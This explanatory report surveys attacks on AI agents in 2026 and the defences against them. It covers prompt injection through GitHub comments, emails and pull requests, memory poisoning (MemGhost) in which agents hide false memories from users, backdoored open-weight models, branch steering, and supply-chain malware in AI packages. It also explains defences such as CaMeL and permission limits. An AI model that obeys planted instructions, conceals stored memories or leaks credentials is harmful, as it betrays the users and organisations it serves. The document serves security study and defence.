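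Researcher Aonan Guan found another way to steal data through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that hostile instructions in GitHub titles and comments made the agents leak passwords and access keys. These could reach the attacker in a GitHub comment or a code change, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. Blocking access to GitHub would have stopped the leak, but the agents needed that access to do their work.

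Attacks that destroy or alter data require only untrusted content and a tool that can change something. An agent that reads a hostile email and has permission to delete files may delete them, even if the files are public and the agent cannot send anything anywhere. Under the same circumstances, the robot could leave a box of medicines at the loading bay. Preventing the agent from sending data out does not stop these attacks, which is one reason some designs restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text.

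### The attacks of July 2026

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) argued that four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 shared an underlying pattern.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when it detects a click on a particular element of the claude.ai website. Manifold Security found that it doesn't check whether a person made the click, so any other extension that can run a script on that site can fake one. By default, the user still has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently, and Manifold rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 instead of 7.7.

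Anthropic had limited outside callers to the nine tasks in May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, which did stop other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary text. Manifold reported the fake click on 21 May. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, unpacked the version current in July and found the flaw still in it. Two months later, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that researchers had shown how one extension could hijack AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Claude.

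The second attack used email to plant a false memory in an agent. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called MemGhost to write the emails. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and acted on it in a later session.

The third experiment put a backdoor into an open-weight model, which anyone can download. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) credits it to Katie Paxton-Fear, who needed only ten malicious training examples to make a model execute remote code. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it took about an hour and cost less than $100. If someone downloads such a model and gives it tools, their system contains a hostile component even before it receives any hostile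 text.

The fourth, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, measured changes to connectors, which link Claude and ChatGPT to other companies' applications, such as Slack and Dropbox. It tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June, and 931 of them changed. Their makers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's input, and 21 that could only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24.

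PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it has an interest in making the changes sound alarming. Most of them look like ordinary product development, but a connector that a hospital approved as read-only in May might have been able to delete files by July. PromptArmor found that such changes rarely come with a notification or a new request for consent. A malicious change would also be hard to spot among so many harmless ones.

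On 22 July, Underhill (2026) described a more typical injection in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*. An attacker hides text in a pull request on Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing code. When a developer's coding agent reads the request, the text can lead the agent to access sensitive data that the developer is allowed to see but the attacker is not.

Constantin is only loosely right about the pattern. The poisoned memory and the Azure case are plainly prompt injection. Manifold also classifies the fake click as injection, but the click triggers Anthropic's own prompt, which the model follows exactly. The backdoor is in the model's weights, and the connectors changed without any attacker.

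All five cases depend on trust that nobody checks again before the system acts. The extension accepts a click because it happened on the right website, and the agent relies on a note because it is in its own memory. People trust a model because they found it on a popular site, or a connector because a colleague approved it months ago. The remedies are less alike. Manifold's proposed fix for the fake click is a single line of code, and a company could deal with changing connectors by approving each new version, but there is no fix that simple for the poisoned memory.

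### How often injection works

Zhang and colleagues tested MemGhost on 56 cases held out from its training. In each case, the attacker could send only one email and received no feedback. In background runs, the agent checked the inbox on a schedule while the user was away. In foreground runs, it checked because the user had asked it to. The table shows the share of cases in which the whole attack succeeded. The first column of figures is for a simple, manually written email that asks the agent to save the false memory and not mention it.

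| Model | Handwritten request, background | MemGhost, background | MemGhost, foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.6% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.7% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

Zhang and colleagues tried five methods of attack using handwritten emails, and none succeeded even once against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. Testing with those emails alone would have made both models seem immune. A low success rate may therefore reflect the weakness of the attacks tested more than the model's resistance.

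The single attempt is also less of a handicap because MemGhost was refined beforehand on an imitation of the victim's agent. The makers of the models in the table have since released newer ones, for which these rates may not hold. But attacks sometimes carry over between models. The newsletter openmatter describes a laboratory test by the research institute AI Now in which a user asks a coding agent, running in autonomous mode, to review a folder of code. One injection worked unchanged on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the agent ran the hostile code without asking for approval. The test shows that the attack transfers, but not how often it works.

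MiniMax-M2.5 had a low foreground rate because it tended to write out its reasoning where the user could see it, which revealed the attack. It still stored the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases. Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by having the user also ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. With this request, the attack's full success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8% for GPT-5.4 in the agent software OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

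That is a large gain for one sentence, but it reveals the attack without preventing it. GPT-5.4 still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user has to read the report and delete the memory, and in a background run nobody is there to read the report. Specialised defences did worse. A detector that inspected each incoming email missed 91.6% of the hostile ones, and a program that audited everything the agent did missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw.

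A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each email works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* emails works is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If 1% of emails work, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a close copy of a failed email will probably fail too. An attacker who keeps sending the same email will therefore do worse than the formula predicts, while one who varies the wording or learns from failures may do better.

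### Use outside the laboratory

The clearest count of memory poisoning in real use in 2026 covers companies promoting themselves. Microsoft's Defender security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct examples of what they call AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which a link plants an instruction in an assistant's memory so that it will favour a company later. According to AlgeriaTech News' *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, 31 companies in 14 industries were responsible. The harm is presumably closer to that of a misleading advertisement than a theft.

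There is less evidence about criminals. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents. This shows intent, but not how many victims there have been.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November 2026, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI tool, and that the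 other steps needed no AI. The theft does not by itself show that criminals are succeeding with hostile text, because a stolen login can be enough to hijack a tool without prompt injection.

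## How can a compound system be built so that hostile text does little harm?

Designers can try to stop a model from obeying hostile instructions, or they can limit the damage when it does. To stop the model from obeying, they can train it, mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request after that text, or put a filter in front of the model. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call all such defences probabilistic, because they only lower the chance that the model obeys. Willison considers catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, since attackers can keep looking for one that works. Even a perfect test result may not carry over to other settings. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a hardened prompt stopped every attack in one test environment but let 1.9% through in another.

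Limiting the damage requires a program outside the model. If the mail tool rejects every recipient outside the hospital, no wording in an email can change that, because the code that compares addresses doesn't follow instructions in emails. This guarantee covers only the actions that somebody thought to specify. *The Same Zero* also describes a check meant to block payments and messages to unapproved recipients. The check inspected fields with singular names, such as "recipient" and "account", so it missed the email tool's fields in the second environment, which were named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

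### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, gives a guarantee of this kind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it extends his own earlier proposal to split an agent between two models. CaMeL has three main parts:

- The planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan, as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It never sees the contents of an email, document or tool result.
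- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and returns a value of the type that the plan asks for, such as an email address. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan and calls the tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe, it tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against policies, rules that people have written in advance.

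Suppose a ward manager tells an assistant built this way to "send the ward's rota to the address in this document", and the document is a letter from a staffing agency. The plan would look roughly like this:

```
rota = get_file("Ward 4 rota")
letter = get_file("Agency letter")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the email address", letter)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=rota)
```

If an attacker hides text in the letter with an instruction to send the patient list too, the assistant does not send it. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and that model cannot call a tool or add a line to the plan.

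A cleverer attacker makes the quarantined model return the attacker's own address. This is a perfectly good email address, so the plan carries on to its last line. In Willison's earlier design, the rota would now leave the hospital. CaMeL's interpreter stops at `send_email`, because it knows that the address came from an untrusted letter and that only ward staff may read the rota. A suitable policy would be

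recipients ⊆ readers(*rota*)

meaning that everyone who receives the rota must be on the list of people who may read it. The attacker isn't on the list, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the manager to approve it.

Rewording the address wouldn't help the attacker, because derived values inherit tags. Kolluri and colleagues give the general rule that a value *z* derived from *x* and *y* has the label *ℓ<sub>z</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>x</sub>* ⊔ *ℓ<sub>y</sub>*, where ⊔ combines the restrictions on both. Anything computed from the letter is therefore untrusted, whatever else went into it.

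The interpreter checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct. If the letter were genuine and the agency new, the check would still stop the same line, and the manager would have to approve the email. The check also lets through false values that break no rule, so if the hidden text substituted the address of another nurse on the ward, the rota would go to the wrong nurse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps in the design. The others are its trust in the user's prompt, which may contain text pasted from elsewhere, and leaks through by-products of computing such as timing.

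### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks, travel agencies and Slack workspaces. The original version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 harmless tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test case combines a harmless task with an attacker's goal, and the hostile text appears in a natural place, such as the body of an email. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains, software then checks the result, such as whether money has moved, so no model has to judge whether the attack worked.

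*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The system that the paper introduces completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and had an interest in the comparison, so 29 may be an underestimate. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this type at up to 30% of AgentDojo tasks.

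*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that enabling CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Without the policies, hostile text still can't add a step to the plan, but the rota in the example would go to the attacker's address. Figures for CaMeL without its policies therefore understate how many tasks are lost when it has the protection the example needs. CaMeL also needs more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens on the median task.

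Most of the lost tasks fail because the planning model has to write its plan before it has seen any data. If the agency's letter gives no address and refers the reader to a website, an ordinary agent can open the website, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already contains that step.

### Successors in 2026

Better models seem to write better plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. None of the tests used policies, so the drop would probably be larger with policies in place.

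They also found that several agents can each run CaMeL and still be insecure together. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, summarised it and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction, which never reached the coordinating agent's planning model but was included in the summary passed to the notification agent. That agent treats whoever calls it as its user, so its planning model processed the instruction as part of a trusted request and added an email to the attacker.

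Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model may read, and another for data, which it may not. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each model. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
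|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without an added defense, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model might still work. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average. Its guarantee covers teams in which each agent takes orders from a single superior. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave teams whose agents communicate freely for later work.

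CaMeLoT, the system from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take and uses a model checker, a program that searches such maps exhaustively, to look for a path that breaks a rule. One of its rules is

**AG**(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

where **AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any plan that could send a direct message to a recipient taken from untrusted data. Rules can also concern order, so a hospital could require a pharmacist's confirmation before any command to the pharmacy door. If a plan fails, the checker returns the offending path and the planning model tries to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would notice only on reaching the forbidden step, perhaps with half the job done. The price is some false alarms, because CaMeLoT assumes that a loop might run any number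 of times and so may reject a safe plan.

Garby and colleagues found two errors in CaMeL's tracking. First, the interpreter updates a variable's tag only when it runs the line that changes the variable. If a secret causes the program to skip that line, the unchanged variable reveals the secret but keeps its "public" tag. Second, whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and a program that can retry without limit can extract the rest bit by bit. A planning model that never reads hostile text is unlikely to write such programs, so these leaks are probably hard to exploit. But they show that CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter being correct.

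Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents with computer-checked proofs about how information can flow. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts. The proofs allow exceptions that a developer openly declares, so they don't guarantee that every attack will fail.

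Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that plans for these agents needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, because the plans have to cover pop-ups and failed clicks that the planning model can't see. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It remained open to what they call branch steering, in which an attacker chooses which part of the plan runs without adding anything to it. For example, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it because the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices.

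### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

Most systems don't use CaMeL, and those that do still need limits on the tools themselves. Under least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires, but in practice it often gets the platform's defaults. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compromised an agent with default permissions on Google Cloud's Vertex AI platform and gained access to a customer's data and to restricted source code in Google's own infrastructure. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates the findings to March. Google later revised its documentation to explain what its agents can access.

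Short-lived credentials limit the harm from a leak because a stolen copy soon stops working. They don't help much against an attacker who is already giving an agent instructions and can use the credential at once. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on a Google tool that runs the Gemini model on GitHub projects. The tool used OIDC, a standard that lets a program prove its identity and receive temporary credentials instead of storing a permanent key. The researchers posted a hostile message in a public GitHub issue, then combined a leaked credentials file with a faulty list of permitted tools to gain editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project.

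A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. How well it protects an agent depends on what other code runs in it. Google's Dialogflow CX is a platform for building customer-service chatbots, and its Code Blocks feature lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. The security company Varonis reports in *Rogue Agent* (2026) that all agents with Code Blocks in the same Google Cloud project shared one environment. Anyone with permission to edit a single agent's workflow could insert code that overwrote the file that ran Code Blocks for all of them.

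The attacker could then read the other agents' conversations and send messages as those agents, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attacker could hide the change from developers by restoring the original Code Block, and Google's logs didn't record the overwritten file. The environment also had open access to the internet, so the attacker could send data out even if the customer had set up Google's barriers against doing so.

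Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google finished fixing it in June 2026. Varonis knows of no attacks that used it. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker needed editing rights, which realistically means a malicious insider or a stolen developer account. An administrator who granted that one permission would reasonably have thought it covered one agent. The attack didn't require deceiving a model, so CaMeL would not have prevented it.

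### Approval by habit

For systems that use the Model Context Protocol, Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary and often the only defence against harmful actions. Approval works if the person reads the request and can recognise a bad one. Willison worries that people who see such requests all day will approve them automatically. His example is Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The argument is plausible, but this anecdote doesn't show how often people approve attacks.

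Many agents request the user's approval for every action with consequences. A system that tracks where data came from can make fewer requests, because it needs approval only when an action would break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that takes these policies into account when it plans. In their example of an email containing ten tasks, an agent that reads the email as untrusted text needs an approval for each task, while Prudentia can request a single approval to trust the email and then do all ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier system of the same type.

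They count approval requests in harmless runs and assume that the user approves them all, so their results don't show whether people would catch an attack. If a user carelessly approved a request caused by a hostile email, that approval would also now cover ten actions instead of one.

### Do useful agents need broad permissions?

People want an assistant that can deal with whatever comes up, and nobody can list in advance every file and tool it will need. Designers of secure agents partly accept this limitation. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, covers a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Crude restrictions can also make an agent much less useful. One defence in AgentDojo picks the tools for a task before the agent starts and withholds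 the rest. In *The Same Zero*'s banking test, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 87.7% with the hardened prompt.

An agent may need broad permissions over a month but rarely needs them all for one task. The delivery robot might eventually use every door in the hospital, but it may need only two to take a box from the pharmacy to ward 4. The system could grant access to those two doors when the nurse requests the delivery and withdraw it when the robot arrives. The permissions would have to follow from the nurse's request and the hospital's floor plan, because if the planner could add a door after reading a notice, whoever wrote the notice could control which doors the robot can open.

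*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) applies this idea in a system called COBRA, which gives each branch of a plan its own permitted tools and destinations. If the plan depends on a critical value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for the value before starting and trusts the answer for that request only. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits strictly. Its evaluation assumes that the attacker already controls the model, and it inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the run, so only the permissions can stop the call.

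The reply seems right for the robot, since a delivery is predictable from the request. It is much weaker for a request such as "deal with everything in my inbox", because the emails determine what needs doing. Permissions for that task would have to cover replying to strangers, opening attachments and changing appointments, which is most of what an attacker would want.

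## How do ordinary software flaws add to attacks on the model?

Limits on an agent's permissions hold only if the programs that enforce them work correctly. The robot's door tool, its document store and CaMeL's interpreter are all ordinary software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one of them may not need to deceive the planner. A flaw can also give an attacker the access needed to deceive the planner.

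### The software around a model

A model's weights do nothing until other programs load and run them. A system like the robot's planner typically depends on several kinds of software:

- a serving engine, such as Xinference, which loads the model into memory and answers requests;
- an orchestration framework, such as LangChain, which connects the model to tools and document stores;
- a gateway, such as LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to models from many providers;
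- libraries, such as PyTorch, which does the arithmetic, and PyTorch Lightning, which organises training;
- model files, often called checkpoints, which store the weights and settings.

Each of these programs uses other packages, which use further packages. Python developers download most of them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection that anyone can add to. In a 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues consider it infeasible to rely on verifying all this code, because there is so much of it, it changes constantly, and the interactions between libraries are hard to model.

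### Four kinds of flaw

Code injection happens when a program runs part of its input as a command. If the command goes to a database, this is usually called SQL injection. In 2026, LiteLLM's gateway had an SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208 (CVE numbers identify publicly reported flaws), in the code that checks a user's access key. The gateway runs this check before it has verified the user, so someone without a valid key could probably have reached the flaw. LiteLLM learned of it through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws, and fixed it in a new release.

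Many checkpoints, the files that store a model's weights, use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call other functions, so opening a hostile checkpoint can run the attacker's code with the permissions of whoever opened it. PyTorch has a setting, `weights_only`, that restricts loading to weights and other simple data. PyTorch Lightning versions up to 2.6.0 loaded checkpoints without this setting, according to *CVE-2026-31221* in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software.

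OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3624* (2026) describes another route, which worked in Lightning versions up to 2.6.5. A checkpoint's settings could name a module, a file of Python code, and Lightning would import and run it. Lightning's developers later fixed the code. The `weights_only` setting might not have helped, because a module's name is only text. A hostile checkpoint of either kind acts sooner than a backdoor in a model's weights, because its code runs before the model has processed any input.

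Path traversal affects programs that build a file's location from a name someone else supplied. If the name contains steps that lead out of the intended folder, an attacker may be able to read files such as stored passwords, or overwrite the program's own files. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Pytorch-Lightning package* lists a path traversal flaw under 2025, in the LightningApp component of PyTorch Lightning 2.3.2 on Windows. A program can prevent path traversal by working out the full location first and refusing anything outside the folder.

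Memory errors occur when a program reads or writes outside the block of memory meant for the data. Python prevents most of them, but the 2024 survey notes that AI systems also contain a lot of C++, which doesn't. A bad read can leak another user's query or part of a model's weights, while a bad write can crash the program, change its data or let an attacker take it over. In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues cite CVE-2024-42479, an out-of-bounds write in software for running Llama models, and point out that such a write can change bits in memory as a hardware attack would, but without access to the hardware. The remedy is to check the size and destination of every write and to install the corrected version promptly.

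### Malicious packages in 2026

These flaws are mistakes. In 2026, attackers also added hostile code on purpose to packages that AI developers already trusted.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its releases, as the suspected origin. Datadog traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March, after which the attackers reached JavaScript packages and a second security scanner before LiteLLM. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware collected keys from developers' machines, and the attackers could use those keys to publish more malicious packages.

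Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could steal credentials even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. On systems that used Kubernetes, software for managing containers across many machines, it tried to install itself on every machine.

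FutureSearch found the attack because the malware had a bug. The hostile file started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until an engineer's computer crashed. The discovery would probably have taken longer if the attackers had tested their code more carefully. The engineer had not chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch explains that the code editor Cursor had automatically started an MCP server, which accepted any version of LiteLLM and so fetched the newest, uploaded minutes earlier. The malware therefore arrived through an agent's tool server, without any prompt injection.

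PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before it quarantined them, which it says took 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's statement gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report only 79 minutes after the upload. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so the number of downloads doesn't equal the number of victims. But it does reflect how many installations accept the newest version, a share PyPI estimates at 40–50% for LiteLLM.

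Attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning on 30 April. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its `lightning` package contained a hidden folder of code that stole credentials when a program imported the package, according to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026). The security company Socket detected the compromise automatically in 18 minutes, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Snyk estimates that the package is normally downloaded about 311,000 times a day. Snyk found the older `pytorch-lightning` package clean, although OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) lists Lightning AI's official advisory under that name.

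The same day, attackers released malicious versions of two packages from Intercom, which makes customer-service software. VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack* reports that Intercom traced this to a local installation of pyannote-audio, a package that had pulled in the malicious Lightning as a dependency. If so, the attack spread from a Python package to JavaScript and PHP packages within a day. Intercom found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

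Attackers had also compromised Xinference on 22 April by taking over a maintainer's account. On 21 October, they released another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. This time a researcher at the security company Upwind reported it within half an hour, and PyPI quarantined it about an hour and three quarters after the upload, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). A month later, two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework used Python's startup process to collect cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) reports that the attackers uploaded both in roughly half an hour.

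PyPI recommends that developers use lock files and cooldowns. A lock file records the exact version and a digital fingerprint of every package, so that an installation cannot silently pick up a new release. A cooldown blocks any release younger than a chosen age, such as three days. In March, users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the attackers controlled LiteLLM's release process and also published malicious images, so anyone who fetched the latest image was at risk.

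A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages on both occasions. But a cooldown works only if someone else finds the problem during the wait, and it can delay security fixes. Staying on an old version can also leave users without fixes. After the April attack, Lightning AI told users to stay on version 2.6.1, which still had the module-loading flaw that its developers fixed later.

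None of these attacks altered a model, but stolen credentials can help someone alter one. SOCRadar lists keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services among the secrets that the March malware collected. If the robot's integrator had installed the malware, the attackers might also have obtained the password to the document store. They could then have planted a ward notice without needing a hospital login.

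### How one flaw makes another attack possible

Retrieval poisoning plants false or hostile text for a model to fetch. The attacker normally needs either permission to write to the data store the model searches or control of a public source that the store copies. *Cascade* describes how a remote user can poison the store with neither. CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in LangChain, lets a user turn a question to the model into a database command of their choosing. Someone who was only supposed to ask questions can therefore add or change entries, which the model may later retrieve when it answers other people.

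The chain works only if the planner retrieves documents from the database that the flaw exposes and LangChain's account has permission to change that database. If the hospital gave that account read-only access, the false notice could not get in this way, even before anyone fixed LangChain. Banerjee and colleagues give no success rate for the combined attack.

The general rule is that one flaw can supply another attack's precondition. Let *K*<sub>0</sub> be the access and knowledge an attacker starts with. For each step *a<sub>i</sub>*, let Pre(*a<sub>i</sub>*) be what the step requires and Gain(*a<sub>i</sub>*) what it provides. The steps can form a chain if, for every *i*,

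Pre(*a<sub>i</sub>*) ⊆ *K*<sub>0</sub> ∪ Gain(*a*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ Gain(*a*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

In the LangChain case, *K*<sub>0</sub> contains only the ability to ask questions. Database injection requires that ability and provides the write access needed for retrieval poisoning.

Banerjee and colleagues give two more combinations. In the first, they put a malicious Python package into a model of the kind shared on the website Hugging Face, and the package sent the attacker users' queries that the attacker couldn't otherwise have seen. The second helps with membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data. Attackers usually train imitations of the model first, but someone who can read the model's confidence scores from the wires inside the machine can skip this step. Physical access is harder for most people to get than the imitations are to train, so combining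 attacks doesn't always make them more practical.

A defender who rates each flaw separately can badly misjudge the risk. The ability to edit delivery notices would be a minor flaw if only porters read them, but the robot's planner also reads them and can open doors. Conversely, an outsider can exploit a flaw in a program that only the planner can call by getting the planner to call it.

### How likely is a whole chain?

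In their main demonstration, Banerjee and colleagues combined a software flaw, a memory fault and a jailbreak to defeat a safety filter and the model behind it. They calculated the success rate of one variant as

0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.75

The 75% comes from multiplying three figures: the chance of causing the fault, the share of harmful prompts that the filter then let through, and the share of prompts for which the researchers produced a jailbreak. It is not a count of complete attacks that worked.

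Whether multiplying is correct depends on how the stages affect one another. Let *S<sub>i</sub>* be the event that stage *i* succeeds. The conditional probability P(*S*<sub>2</sub> | *S*<sub>1</sub>) is the chance that the second stage succeeds when the first has succeeded, which means

P(*S*<sub>2</sub> | *S*<sub>1</sub>) = P(*S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>2</sub>) / P(*S*<sub>1</sub>)

Multiplying both sides by P(*S*<sub>1</sub>) gives the chance that both succeed. Treating those two stages as a single event and adding a third, then a fourth, gives the formula for any chain:

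P(*S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *S<sub>n</sub>*) = P(*S*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*S*<sub>2</sub> | *S*<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(*S<sub>n</sub>* | *S*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *S*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

Every factor after the first is therefore a success rate among attempts in which all earlier stages worked. Rates from separate experiments can replace these factors only if success at one stage doesn't change the odds of success at the next.

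Banerjee and colleagues obtained their three rates separately. The 0.973 comes from another research group's work on memory faults, under different conditions. Banerjee's group measured the 0.94 on 50 harmful prompts, apparently without the extra text that the jailbreak adds, which the filter would also receive in a complete attack. The 0.82 represents 41 prompts out of 50, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%. That range alone would put the product of the three rates between 63% and 82%.

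The choice of models probably matters more. The model that answered the prompts had one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the filter had eight billion. Producing the jailbreaks also required the model's weights. If a model's weights are secret, an attacker would need a jailbreak made on a public model to work on it too. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this can happen, but none of the factors they multiply accounts for it.

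The product omits two more stages, which is the same as giving each a probability of 1. One is exploiting the initial software flaw. The other is getting a program onto the same physical machine as the victim, which the threat model assumes. The table shows how much these assumptions matter. All its figures except the 75% are illustrative rather than measured.

| Assumption | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
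|---|---|
| Both missing stages always succeed | 75% |
| The attacker gets onto the right machine one time in ten | 7.5% |
| The same, and the software flaw works half the time | About 4% |
| The software flaw always works, and the attacker can make 20 independent attempts to get onto the right machine, each with a one-in-ten chance | About 66% |

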